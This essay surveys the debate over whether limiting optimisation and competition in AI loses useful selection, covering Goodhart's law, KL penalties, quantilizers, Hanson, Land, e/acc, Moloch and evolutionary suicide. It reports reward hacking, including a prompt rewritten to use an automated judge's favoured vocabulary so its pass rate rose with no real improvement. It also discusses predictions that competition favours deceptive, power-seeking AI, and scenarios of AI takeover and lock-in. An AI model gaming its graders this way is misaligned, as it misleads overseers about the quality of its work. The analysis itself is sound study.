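# Does limiting optimisation in AI systems give up useful selection pressure for safety?

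## What is limited, what selects, and what each side claims

Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest on some objective, and developers use it to build nearly all modern AI systems. To make a chatbot, for example, a company first trains a language model to predict text, then adjusts it so that its answers score higher with a program that stands in for human judges. Selection continues once the system is on sale, as customers choose some models over others, companies copy the designs that do well, and the rest fall out of use. Researchers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether to limit these processes. Some fear that limits would block the trial and competition that produce good systems. Others reply that limits prevent irreversible failures, and that competition favours the systems that spread best, whether they are good or bad.

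### Measures that become targets

What people want from an AI system, such as truthful answers or safe advice, is hard to measure, so developers optimise a substitute, called a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the usual method for chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to raise the reward model's score. That score reduces many human concerns to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score.

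Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring what it was meant to measure once people make it a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people try to use them for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, quote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

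*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, so this works better than choosing at random, but it also passes over a quick, skilful player for a clumsy one who is two centimetres taller. As the team selects for greater height, each extra centimetre may help less. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) explains why in statistical terms. Even when a measure correlates strongly with the goal across all options, the correlation may be close to zero or even negative among the top 1% by that measure.

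*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, all of which can affect the basketball team. Choosing the clumsy player is a "regressional" failure, which follows from any imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. An "extremal" failure occurs at the far end of the scale, where the tallest people on record had growth disorders and walked with difficulty. Thick-soled shoes would raise measured height without improving anyone's play, which is a "causal" failure. Candidates who learn of the rule may stand on their toes, which is an "adversarial" failure.

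Reward hacking is the common name in AI for scoring well on a proxy in ways that fail the proxy's purpose. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a working product. The system had to identify defects and give reasons, which an automated judge marked. A revision of the system's written instructions adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, and the pass rate for reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

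The damage a flawed proxy does depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a process searches for whatever scores highest. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with pressure and comes from the proxy, regardless of what the optimiser intends. One simple way to add pressure is best-of-n, in which a program generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Wahi calculates the exact effect for an invented case with five possible outputs and a proxy that overrates two rare, poor ones. Without selection, the average true value is 0.31 on a scale from zero to one. As n grows, the average rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, because a large enough batch almost always contains the output that the proxy overrates most.

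Critics of limits do not want to lose the benefit shown in the curve's early climb, while others want limits because of the later fall. Wahi chose the numbers to show this pattern, and not every faulty proxy produces it. If a proxy overstates the value of every output by the same amount, the ranking stays correct and more selection does no harm.

### Selection in training and selection in competition

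Selection pressure is how strongly differences between variants affect which ones people or procedures keep, copy or use. In training, a developer's procedure selects the outputs, programs or model changes that score well. In competition, users, markets or rivals determine which AI systems, firms or cultures spread. A developer can inspect a training procedure, change its objective or switch it off, but nobody has that kind of control over a market.

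The biologists Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, similarly distinguish human-controlled "breeding" of AI systems from an "ecosystem" in which the systems copy themselves, with inherited differences, outside anyone's control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want regulators to have measurable thresholds for telling when a system has moved towards the ecosystem condition. Ordinary commerce is somewhere between the two, because no single person decides which AI products succeed, but people still do the buying, copying and switching off.

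Writers often confuse selection through competition between companies with selection within training. A restraint inside one company's training run leaves customers as free as before to choose among companies, so the fact that rivalry between firms has given people better products does not show that developers should leave training unrestrained. Conversely, a law limiting which values AI systems may hold would narrow the range of systems in competition, but each company could still optimise as hard as it liked.

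People who fear selection also make this slide, according to the philosophers Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*. They dispute the claim that AI systems will turn selfish because they vary, pass on traits and differ in success, which are the minimal conditions for natural selection. Boudry (2025) points out in *The Selfish Machine* that dogs bred by humans meet the same conditions, and most breeds are friendly. So it matters who or what selects, and by which standard.

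The two processes affect each other. When a company trains on its users' ratings, popularity becomes a proxy, and losing customers gives a company a reason to weaken its restraints.

### The limits in dispute

One kind of limit keeps a system near its base policy, the reference behaviour from which optimisation starts. Developers commonly do this with a KL penalty, a charge for moving the system's output probabilities away from those of the base policy. Training then maximises

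average proxy score − β × KL divergence from the base policy.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate. The developer sets β, which controls how strongly that separation is penalised. The penalty is used because, as Wang and colleagues explain, a reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from. But staying close does not guarantee a good result. In a second version of Wahi's five-output case, the proxy overrates the most common output, and selection lowers the true value below its starting level.

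Developers can also stop early by ending a training run, capping the number of candidates in best-of-n, or limiting the number of revisions to a prompt. It is hard to know when to stop, because true value may start to fall while the proxy score is still rising. Wahi therefore wants stopping rules to rest on separate evidence of quality that is protected from the optimiser.

Mild optimisation, or settling for good enough, would build restraint into how the system chooses. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI told to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, while a less restrained one might fill galaxies with pink cars to make success slightly more certain. A simple threshold does not ensure mildness, because a rule that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success also accepts one with a 99.999999% chance, however extreme its methods. One proposed remedy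 is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of actions, ranked by the proxy objective and weighted by the base policy.

Other limits rule out particular actions. An agent without access to the answer key cannot copy from it, whether its skill came from training, selection or a prompt. Such a rule covers only the routes its designers thought to close. It must also withstand commercial competition, in which a less scrupulous firm might replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law" (Hendrycks, 2023, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*).

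Slowing development applies to whole companies or to the industry. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for this in September 2026. In November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a delay does not change the proxy, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with the time.

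### Three questions about good outcomes

"Good" means good by human standards, or by broader moral standards that may also count the interests of animals or AI systems. "Fit" describes whatever survives and spreads in its environment, and "high-scoring" describes whatever does well on a proxy. A computer virus that infects millions of machines is fit but bad for nearly everyone. Wahi's revised prompt was high-scoring but no better at the job.

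Confusing these words can make an argument seem stronger than it is. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that capitalism might produce "more adaptive AI cultures". A reader replied that "adaptive" covered several things: a culture's power to spread, its effect on how many children its members have, an AI system's power to earn money and so get itself copied, and its usefulness to human culture. Success in one sense does not imply success in another. The reader gave the example of modern capitalist cultures, which are rich but have low birth rates.

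The dispute contains three separate questions:

- Do limits lose something valuable?
- Do limits prevent irreversible failure, after which no correction or further trial is possible?
- Does selection alone lead to good outcomes?

Only some failures bear on the question about irreversibility. Wahi's prompt was an easy mistake to reverse, since an engineer could read it and restore the old version. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI systems could become embedded in society and extend their influence in ways that people cannot reverse.

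A person can consistently answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third. A limit may prevent some excellent systems from being developed and still be worth having, if the unlimited process risks an accident that ends all further trials. The loss of good systems also doesn't show that free competition would have favoured them, because competition can produce many good variants and still spread the bad ones faster.

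Amodei's position comes close to this combination. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits, that building it too fast is reckless, and that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom. The "no" applies to competition left to itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that companies can also pull one another towards safer practice, for instance when job candidates tell the firms they turned down which safety policy decided their choice. In the same essay, Amodei rejects a full pause but still asks for legislation.

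### The main positions

Hanson believes that human cultures are drifting away from what sustains them because too little selection now acts on their norms. Competition among AI systems might supply the missing selection, but forcing those systems to follow human values could prevent it from doing so. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counts this as a neglected drawback of AI safety efforts. The philosopher Nick Land goes further and values the growth of intelligence above any goal people might set for it.

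*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a more guarded claim about selection. Its author doubts that an AI able to reflect on and improve itself would stay bound to a narrow goal left over from training, but does not promise that the result would be safe or kind to humans.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition among corporations and militaries to favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power, even if some developers build altruistic ones. His proposed remedies include careful design of the systems' motives, constraints on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

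Boudry and Friederich answer that AI systems are currently more like domestic animals than wild ones. They argue that as long as people choose which systems to build and release, even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

Müller and colleagues trust breeding less, arguing that testers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss a rare catastrophic fault. They want regulation now, on the principle that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the damage could be irreversible.

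Researchers on reward hacking mostly study what happens when training optimises hard for a flawed measure, rather than markets. Wang and colleagues want developers to improve the measure and also to limit how far optimisation can move a system away from outputs on which the measure is reliable. They want both because limiting optimisation does not fix a bad measure, and even an improved measure can fail under enough optimisation pressure.

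## Arguments that selection should be left free, and the replies

Most research on reward hacking assumes that developers should choose an AI system's goals and hold the system to them. Robin Hanson, Nick Land and the effective accelerationists, a movement that wants technology and markets to grow faster, doubt this. In different ways, they expect open competition to produce better or stronger values than a developer would choose.

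### Cultural drift and AI capitalism

Hanson's argument begins with human cultures, and AI enters only as a possible cure. Two posts on Overcoming Bias supply its steps:

1. Some features of a culture, such as its norms and marks of status, improve only when whole cultures compete and the less successful ones shrink or disappear.
2. Compared with a few centuries ago, the world's cultures are more alike, face weaker selection and change faster from within.
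3. Their norms are therefore probably drifting away from what keeps a culture going.
4. Capitalism could select strongly among AI cultures, if people let it.
5. Laws tying AI systems to human values would stop those cultures from varying.

Hanson concludes that AI safety efforts could block the cure for drift.

The argument depends on a difference between things people can change alone and things they cannot. A musician can try a new kind of song, and it spreads within the culture if others like it. It is much harder for one person to try a new norm about marriage or honour, because neighbours enforce the old one. Hanson compares such norms to traits shared by a whole species, which improve through selection among species.

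Falling birth rates are Hanson's main evidence of harmful drift. He expects shrinking populations to halt innovation after a little more than half a century's worth of progress at past rates. Digital minds, meaning human-level AI systems or emulations of human brains, could replace the missing people. They would not automatically escape drift, because minds modelled on humans would absorb human culture too. But if regulators let companies copy them faster than the economy grew, wages would fall to subsistence level. Poverty, disease and war could then eliminate failing cultures, as they did several centuries ago.

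In the second Overcoming Bias post, Hanson describes two ways people might prevent this. They might love AI systems too much and shield them from the market, as they shield one another, or fear them too much and pass laws binding the systems to human culture.

Hanson calls harmful drift plausible, though not obvious. Low fertility shows that modern norms are poor at producing children, but norms that fail in that way can still be just or make people happy. The proposed cure also changes who benefits. The reader who complained that "adaptive" had several meanings also asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Hanson states that an AI economy with no people in it would solve the population problem only if digital minds fully substitute for human ones, and a critic can reject that condition.

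If the digital minds can suffer, a process that works by keeping them at subsistence may also be bad for them, even as it improves their cultures. Another reader wondered whether people could easily prevent poverty, disease and war in a virtual world. Perhaps they could, but doing so would also remove much of the selection Hanson relies on.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants Hanson's premise that, even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants built a world that seemed worthless to us. He argues that this would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to steer it more, the opposite of Hanson's conclusion. Steering need not fix today's opinions in place, since people can leave room for changes they would endorse after reflection.

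Hanson replies that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not impose Greek values on them. Carlsmith thinks this proves little, because nearly any creature, even one that wants to maximise suffering, is glad of the process that gave it its values. A better test is whether the Greeks would have approved of the change in values after thinking it through. Aristotle might have come to see that slavery was wrong, and then blocking abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson does not think reasoning drives most changes in values, so he cannot use this defence. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what future minds will care about.

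Lantz paraphrases a debate over the same disagreement in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson responds that values have changed greatly throughout history and that people should expect this to continue. His prediction is sound, but it doesn't address Grace's claim, which was about whether the change would be good.

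Hanson does accept some deliberate control, and elsewhere proposes that people learn to manage cultures, adopt more competent forms of government, and come to value adaptation more. Hanson therefore disagrees with most safety researchers mainly about what control should aim for, since Hanson wants people to steer towards cultures that last and they want AI systems to respect human values.

### Selection for intelligence

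Land applies his argument to single minds as well as cultures, and directs it against the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines this thesis as the view that an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction on what it ultimately wants. The usual example is a "paperclip maximiser", a brilliant AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. On the weak form, a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake is possible. The strong form adds that this mind need not be twisted or inefficient, and that pursuing paperclips is no harder for it than making them is in practice. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and the paperclip-wanting mind could reason in the same way.

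Land replies that selection favours some goals over others. An agent can reach nearly any goal more easily if it survives, gathers resources and becomes more capable. Most writers call these aims instrumental, meaning useful for something else. Land thinks they are the only final goals that matter, because nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. He argues that an AI devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete one held back by outside goals, so selection leads to intelligence that cultivates itself.

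Land also welcomes this result, and he needs a further argument to justify that. In a familiar thought experiment, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he opposes murder and can see that the pill would lead to it. Land changes the pill so that it greatly increases intelligence and may alter Gandhi's values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Land argues that refusing this pill means placing some fixed value above thought itself, and that nobody can defend that choice by reasoning without already relying on thought.

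The last step does not follow. A person can use reasoning to decide that some risks to other people are too great, just as someone can use a map to decide not to travel. Gandhi's ignorance of his future values is also a reason for caution, since he might become a murderer. Carlsmith takes the moral objection further by arguing that if strength is what deserves loyalty, it deserves loyalty even when the strong fill prison camps, or when the winner is a mindless replicating sludge. He thinks few accelerationists would go that far.

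*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, published in April 2026, defends the part of Land's case that concerns prediction. Its author accepts that a paperclip maximiser is possible, and that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it. The dispute is over which minds would last:

1. A highly capable agent keeps revising the concepts with which it understands the world.
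2. An agent with a narrow goal must keep translating that goal into the new concepts, and must resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable.
3. This work uses computing power that a rival devoted to intelligence could spend on competing.
4. In a long and ruthless competition, the rival will tend to win.

So among agents that improve themselves and compete, narrow goals left over from training should become rare.

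Arbital's answer to this kind of argument is that a paperclip maximiser can do science without valuing science, because it can see that knowledge will bring more paperclips later. If a critic can see that curiosity would help, a sufficiently intelligent maximiser can see it too. It would also protect its goal for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the first pill. The essay grants that agents can pursue knowledge as a means, but expresses doubt that this arrangement would survive repeated reflection and surprises.

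Much then depends on how much of an agent's resources translation uses, which the essay doesn't estimate. If keeping the idea of a paperclip up to date took a millionth of the agent's computing power, better luck or an earlier start could easily make up for it. If translation used a large share, that would count against the strong form of orthogonality, and Arbital accepts that special difficulties in preserving a goal would count against it too.

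If translating goals takes a lot of extra work, human values would be at a disadvantage too. Fairness and friendship are harder to define than a paperclip, so an agent that cared about them would presumably have more translating to do. If competition removes goals that take more work to maintain, it may remove benevolent goals before the goal of making paperclips. The author agrees that the argument does not imply that AI systems would love humans. If the argument works at all, it therefore gives anyone who wants AI systems to stay benevolent a reason to limit competition.

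Human history gives this argument mixed support. Evolution gave people drives for status and exploration, and the author observes that general intelligence turned these into abstract mathematics and space rockets. People also invented birth control and built monasteries, even though monks leave few descendants. These cases suggest that intelligence can lead goals away from their evolutionary origins, but they don't show that goals then move towards whatever wins in competition.

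The author regards early lock-in as the strongest objection. An AI with a foolish goal need not survive endless competition if it wins once, quickly enough to disable every rival. The reply is that such an AI would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. But a paperclip maximiser could use intelligence for these tasks without valuing it for its own sake, and with its rivals gone, nobody would be left to punish a small inefficiency. The author admits that the theory would be much less comforting if lock-in came first, and early lock-in is the case that matters most for irreversible failure.

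One reader pointed to ants, which are enormously successful without much individual intelligence, and suggested that simple digital agents might beat very clever ones by being fast, numerous and varied. These agents would copy themselves using almost no resources and steal useful mechanisms from competitors. Someone replied in the thread that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. This answers the ant example better than it answers the objection about digital agents, which might well compete for the same computers. Another reader had trouble stating the essay's claim precisely enough to bet on it.

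The author does list findings that would count against the theory, such as capable models that keep their exact training goals through major changes in how they understand the world. The author also concedes that most near-term danger is likely to come from brittle systems that have money, hacking ability or access to automated laboratories, but little capacity for reflection. An argument about what reflective minds would become after long competition gives no reason to lift limits on systems like these.

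### The thermodynamic argument

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, takes its case from physics. According to Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, the energy available to do work, and turn it into entropy, a measure of disorder.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly effective ways of doing this.
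3. Populations adapt faster when their members vary more.
4. Central control reduces variation, and no regulator understands a society well enough to steer it.

People should therefore let markets explore new technologies, including AI, and help the process along. Jezos calls this following the "will of the universe".

The physics comes from Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation but finds that it cannot support such a broad conclusion. England considered a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force does work on it. The Earth is such a system, since sunlight drives it and it radiates heat into space, but the universe as a whole is not, because it has no known outside source of energy.

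Even where the theory applies, how much energy a state dissipates is only one of four factors that affect which state is more likely. The others are how close the state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse, and how much dissipation varies between the possible routes. A patch of ground with a tree and a patch of bare soil turn sunlight into heat at about the same rate, so dissipation gives no particular advantage to the tree. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as the Earth but has no life.

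Entropy is also a poor measure of a good future. Someone who wanted to maximise it would produce more of it by throwing nutrients into a black hole than by feeding them to bacteria. For any realistic black hole formed from a star, no number of bacterial generations would make up the difference.

The claim about variation rests on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which relates the growth of average fitness to the variance in fitness. Suppose a market contains equal numbers of two AI programs, and in each period users replace each copy of the first with one new copy and each copy of the second with three. The average copying rate is 2 and its variance is 1. In the next period the second program makes up three-quarters of the total, and the average rate rises to 2.5. The increase of 0.5 equals the variance divided by the original average.

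Without variation, the average would not have risen, so Jezos is right that variation matters to adaptation. But the calculation gives the same result whether the second program is a better tutor or a more addictive game. It measures only fitness, so showing that the fitter program is good for anyone requires a further argument.

Likewise, the advice does not follow from the physics. One reader imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* adds that a tendency people can choose to resist is not much like a law of nature, since someone thrown from an aeroplane cannot choose whether to fall. If the tendency were irresistible, it would not need a movement to promote it.

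Only the point about ignorance survives, and it does not depend on thermodynamics. Regulators often cannot predict what a technology will be good for, and many firms trying different things may discover uses that no planner would have thought of. Losing those discoveries is a real drawback of broad restrictions. But the point supports competition in which somebody can drop the failures and the winners have to please customers, and it gives much less support to trials that could end all later trials.

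### Competition that wears values away

The opposing argument also starts from selection. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. An observer who measured only technology might see such a world as progress.

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, explains how this could happen without anyone wanting it. In a "multipolar trap", many parties compete for one thing, and each can gain an advantage by giving up something else it values. Once one does, the others must follow or lose. In the end, they have all lost what they gave up and may be no better placed against one another than before. Hendrycks's Darwinian argument applies similar reasoning to AI systems.

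*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Assadi, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have picked. Assadi says the rise of farming may be a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Larger farming populations tended to win fights over territory, so over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Probably few people would have chosen this outcome, and nobody was in a position to choose.

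Farming also shows that an unchosen development need not be bad. It was hard on early farmers, yet nearly everything in modern civilisation depends on it. Assadi therefore defines an evolutionary future without calling it good or bad. But if the best possible future is vastly better than a decent one, even a moderate mismatch between fitness and moral worth could lose most of the value that was possible.

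People have become richer and freer during the past two centuries of competition, which seems to be evidence against such fears. Assadi suspects that this period is unusual. Income per person cannot grow forever on fixed resources, and population growth could eventually push it back towards subsistence. Technology has also changed so fast that the institutions that compete best at any one level of technology have had little time to displace the others. If technical change slowed, the competitive pressure could return.

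*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* disputes the premise that everyone is selfish, and argues that niceness can triumph if people are, say, 95% selfish instead of 100%. A little goodwill can help people keep agreements that pure self-interest would break. But it helps less if competition replaces people who are 95% selfish with rivals who are wholly selfish, the process that worries Bostrom and Assadi.

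Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, separates two problems that Alexander's essay tends to conflate. One is the arms race, in which both sides would rather have fewer weapons and spend the savings on something else, so a trustworthy agreement could help both. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

Agreements do not help against a rival that likes the destructive behaviour for its own sake, because it has no reason to accept a truce. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even paperclips, would hesitate and might lose the race.

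This case tests what Carlsmith calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever works and then use what they gain for good ends. The assumption may also fail in more ordinary ways. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, have fragile humans to protect, or stop to think about harm that a reckless competitor ignores.

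Carlsmith admits that the locust example is slightly unfair, because it picks the rival best suited to win out of all possible rivals. A commenter thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space. On that estimate, ignoring locusts altogether would lose around 20% of the future's expected value. The estimate is a guess about the physics of distant wars, but a 20% loss would still be very large.

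An audience member argued that competition may promote goodness, because markets reward firms for giving people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve wants in proportion to the money behind them. People benefit from markets today because they have money to spend. If unconscious AI systems owned most of the wealth, a thriving market might supply one system with staples and another with paperclips.

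A world of locusts might also be less bleak than the name suggests. Its inhabitants would need to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outwit one another, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, that world would contain a good deal of consciousness. Jezos goes further, asserting that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a disadvantage. Assadi reports that Bostrom raised the opposite possibility, that digital minds could lose consciousness if it did not help them compete economically. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to settle this, and Carlsmith thinks the chance of a very bad result is too high to let competition run unchecked.

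### Values that selection made

Defenders of competition make a good point when they reply that it created the human values it is accused of destroying. Millidge (2025) argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that kindness, friendship and loyalty evolved because groups that cooperated beat individuals who did not. Anger helps creatures punish cheats, and curiosity helps them explore. Ideas such as honour and justice then let societies teach cooperation to people born without them. If harsh competition produced these traits and ideas once, it might do so again among AI systems.

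Millidge thinks several conditions made it possible. No individual was stronger than everyone else combined, so coalitions could restrain bullies. Trade could leave both sides better off. People met repeatedly and remembered who had cheated them. They also could not calculate the best moment to betray each other, so they relied on simple rules such as not stealing.

AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than humans do. They could have longer memories, communicate faster and perhaps inspect one another's thoughts, which would make cheating difficult. But one system might become more powerful than all the others together. Systems might also be clever enough to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them. Millidge expects they could still cooperate in that case, but without values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

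Cooperation among AI systems need not include people. A reader of Millidge's talk compared it to cooperation among corporations, which build reputations and keep agreements. The reader would consider a world containing only corporations dead, however useful those habits are. Humans evolved to care about each other partly because they needed each other, but advanced AI systems may not need humans for anything. The origin of human kindness is therefore evidence that competition can produce kindness among rough equals, but much weaker evidence that AI systems would be kind to people.

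The evolutionary origin of human values also raises a doubt about using them as a standard. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate it with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Some philosophers argue that natural selection is like the pill, because it shaped human values by favouring those that helped people reproduce, whether or not they were correct.

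If this is right, tying powerful AI systems to present human values could lock in a mistake. That supports Hanson's worry about alignment, but not the idea that further selection would correct the mistake. If selection did not track moral truth when it shaped humans, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do so when it shapes machines.

Dale and Saad cite philosophers who make a more limited argument, that evolution undermines selfish values but not impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Other philosophers think that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, in which case the origin of those attitudes matters less. Dale and Saad call the whole family of arguments extremely controversial, but think that even unsound ones can reasonably lower people's confidence in particular moral views. They favour a "parliamentary" approach to AI alignment, in which several moral views share influence.

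### The power needed to restrain competition

If competition threatens what people value, somebody needs the power to restrain it, and that power could itself be dangerous. Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but harmful. Strong agreements among many states could do the same. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them.

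Assuming that nothing else would work, and leaving aside extinction and AI takeover, Assadi derives a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who put these three chances at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance of a future that almost nobody chose. Assadi does not recommend any particular numbers. The calculation is meant to show that dismissing the danger requires high confidence that at least one of the safeguards will exist.

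Alexander wants the most thorough remedy, a "Gardener" who would rule the universe for the sake of human values. Bostrom similarly argues that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits succeed. Alexander recognises the danger, writing in a passage Carlsmith quotes that with perfect coordination from above "you risk Stalin", while complete freedom leaves everyone stuck in the traps.

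A bad world government might be very hard to remove. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state would have no freer neighbours to show its subjects or its rulers a better way to live. It could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Hanson has suggested that a government without rivals might slowly decay, much as old firms and legal systems do. Lock-in by such a government would also be an irreversible failure, so restraint can cause the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent.

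Carlsmith takes this danger seriously and compares the most controlling remedies to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. People who support central control tend to picture the best version of it, but they may get an incompetent or tyrannical one. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least when it involves locust-like values. When an audience member suggested permitting all values except the locusts', Carlsmith agreed that such a narrow ban would make the problem easier if the other ways good values might lose turned out to be minor.

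Many limits on AI need far less power than this. A company can stop a training run early or keep a model close to its base policy without governing anyone else, and a government can require safety tests while leaving firms free to compete on price and quality. Hanson's objection and the fear of tyranny apply most strongly to rules that dictate the values of every AI system in the world, and least to a developer's restraints on its own product.

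## What biological evolution shows about selection and good outcomes

Millidge uses evolution to explain why people are kind, while Hendrycks uses it to predict that machines will be selfish. Both arguments have support from biology, because natural selection can operate in very different circumstances.

Evolution by natural selection needs only the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals vary, pass on their traits, and reproduce at different rates because of those traits. Boudry and Friederich explain that none of these conditions requires DNA, so languages, products and computer programs can meet them too.

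### Winning a larger share of a shrinking population

A type's absolute fitness is the average number of descendants each member leaves. Its relative fitness compares that number with the numbers for rival types, and only relative fitness affects which type's share of the population grows. If red beetles leave 0.9 descendants each and green beetles leave 0.8, the red share grows while both colours die out.

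A worked example shows how selection can turn a growing population into a shrinking one. Suppose some grazing animals are restrained and leave grass to regrow, while others are selfish and eat all they can. Let x be the share of selfish animals. In each generation, the numbers of each type multiply by these factors:

- restrained: 1.05 − 0.20x
- selfish: 1.1 × (1.05 − 0.20x)

With no selfish animals, the population grows by 5% per generation. Each selfish animal lowers growth for the whole herd, including itself, but always does 10% better than its restrained neighbours. A herd of 1,000 with ten selfish members develops as follows:

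| Generation | Selfish share | Population | Next growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 | 1.049 |
| 25 | 10% | 3,100 | 1.040 |
| 48 | 49% | 5,400 | 0.998 |
| 75 | 93% | 2,200 | 0.945 |
| 100 | 99% | 450 | 0.936 |

Once nearly every animal is selfish, the population shrinks by 6.5% per generation (1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935), halving about every ten generations. A few restrained newcomers could not rescue it, because their numbers would fall faster, by 15% per generation.

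The fitter type becomes more common in every generation, yet average fitness falls. In the earlier example of Fisher's theorem, average fitness rose because neither AI program's success made copying harder for the other.

In the grazing example, the damage depends on the proportion of selfish animals, so it continues no matter how few animals remain. In nature, by contrast, a smaller population may give its food supply time to recover, and *Causes of maladaptation* describes species that go through booms and busts for this reason. But selection can also favour individuals that each consume more, which can degrade their surroundings even if the population does not grow.

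### Evolutionary suicide

Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when a viable population adapts in a way that makes it unable to persist. *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) presents this as an alternative to the usual explanation of extinction, that a species could not adapt to a changed environment. López-Sepulcre and Rankin, in *Can adaptation lead to extinction?*, credit J. B. S. Haldane with the idea that what benefits individuals may not benefit their population.

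Many models of the process resemble the grazing example. Parvinen and Dieckmann explain in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (2013) that when a trait's payoff depends on how common the trait is, its effects on the environment can make individuals' interests diverge from the population's.

*Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* models microbes in a vessel with a steady flow of nutrients. Cooperators make an enzyme that turns the nutrient into food, and cheaters eat the food without making the enzyme. Cooperators can survive indefinitely on their own, but if even a few cheaters appear, the ratio of cooperators to cheaters always falls, until too little enzyme remains and both types die out.

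Mutual harm can have the same result. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* models a plant and a fungus that normally trade resources. Under some conditions, each gains an advantage by taking a resource it does not need, because the loss weakens its partner. The damage escalates until both populations go extinct.

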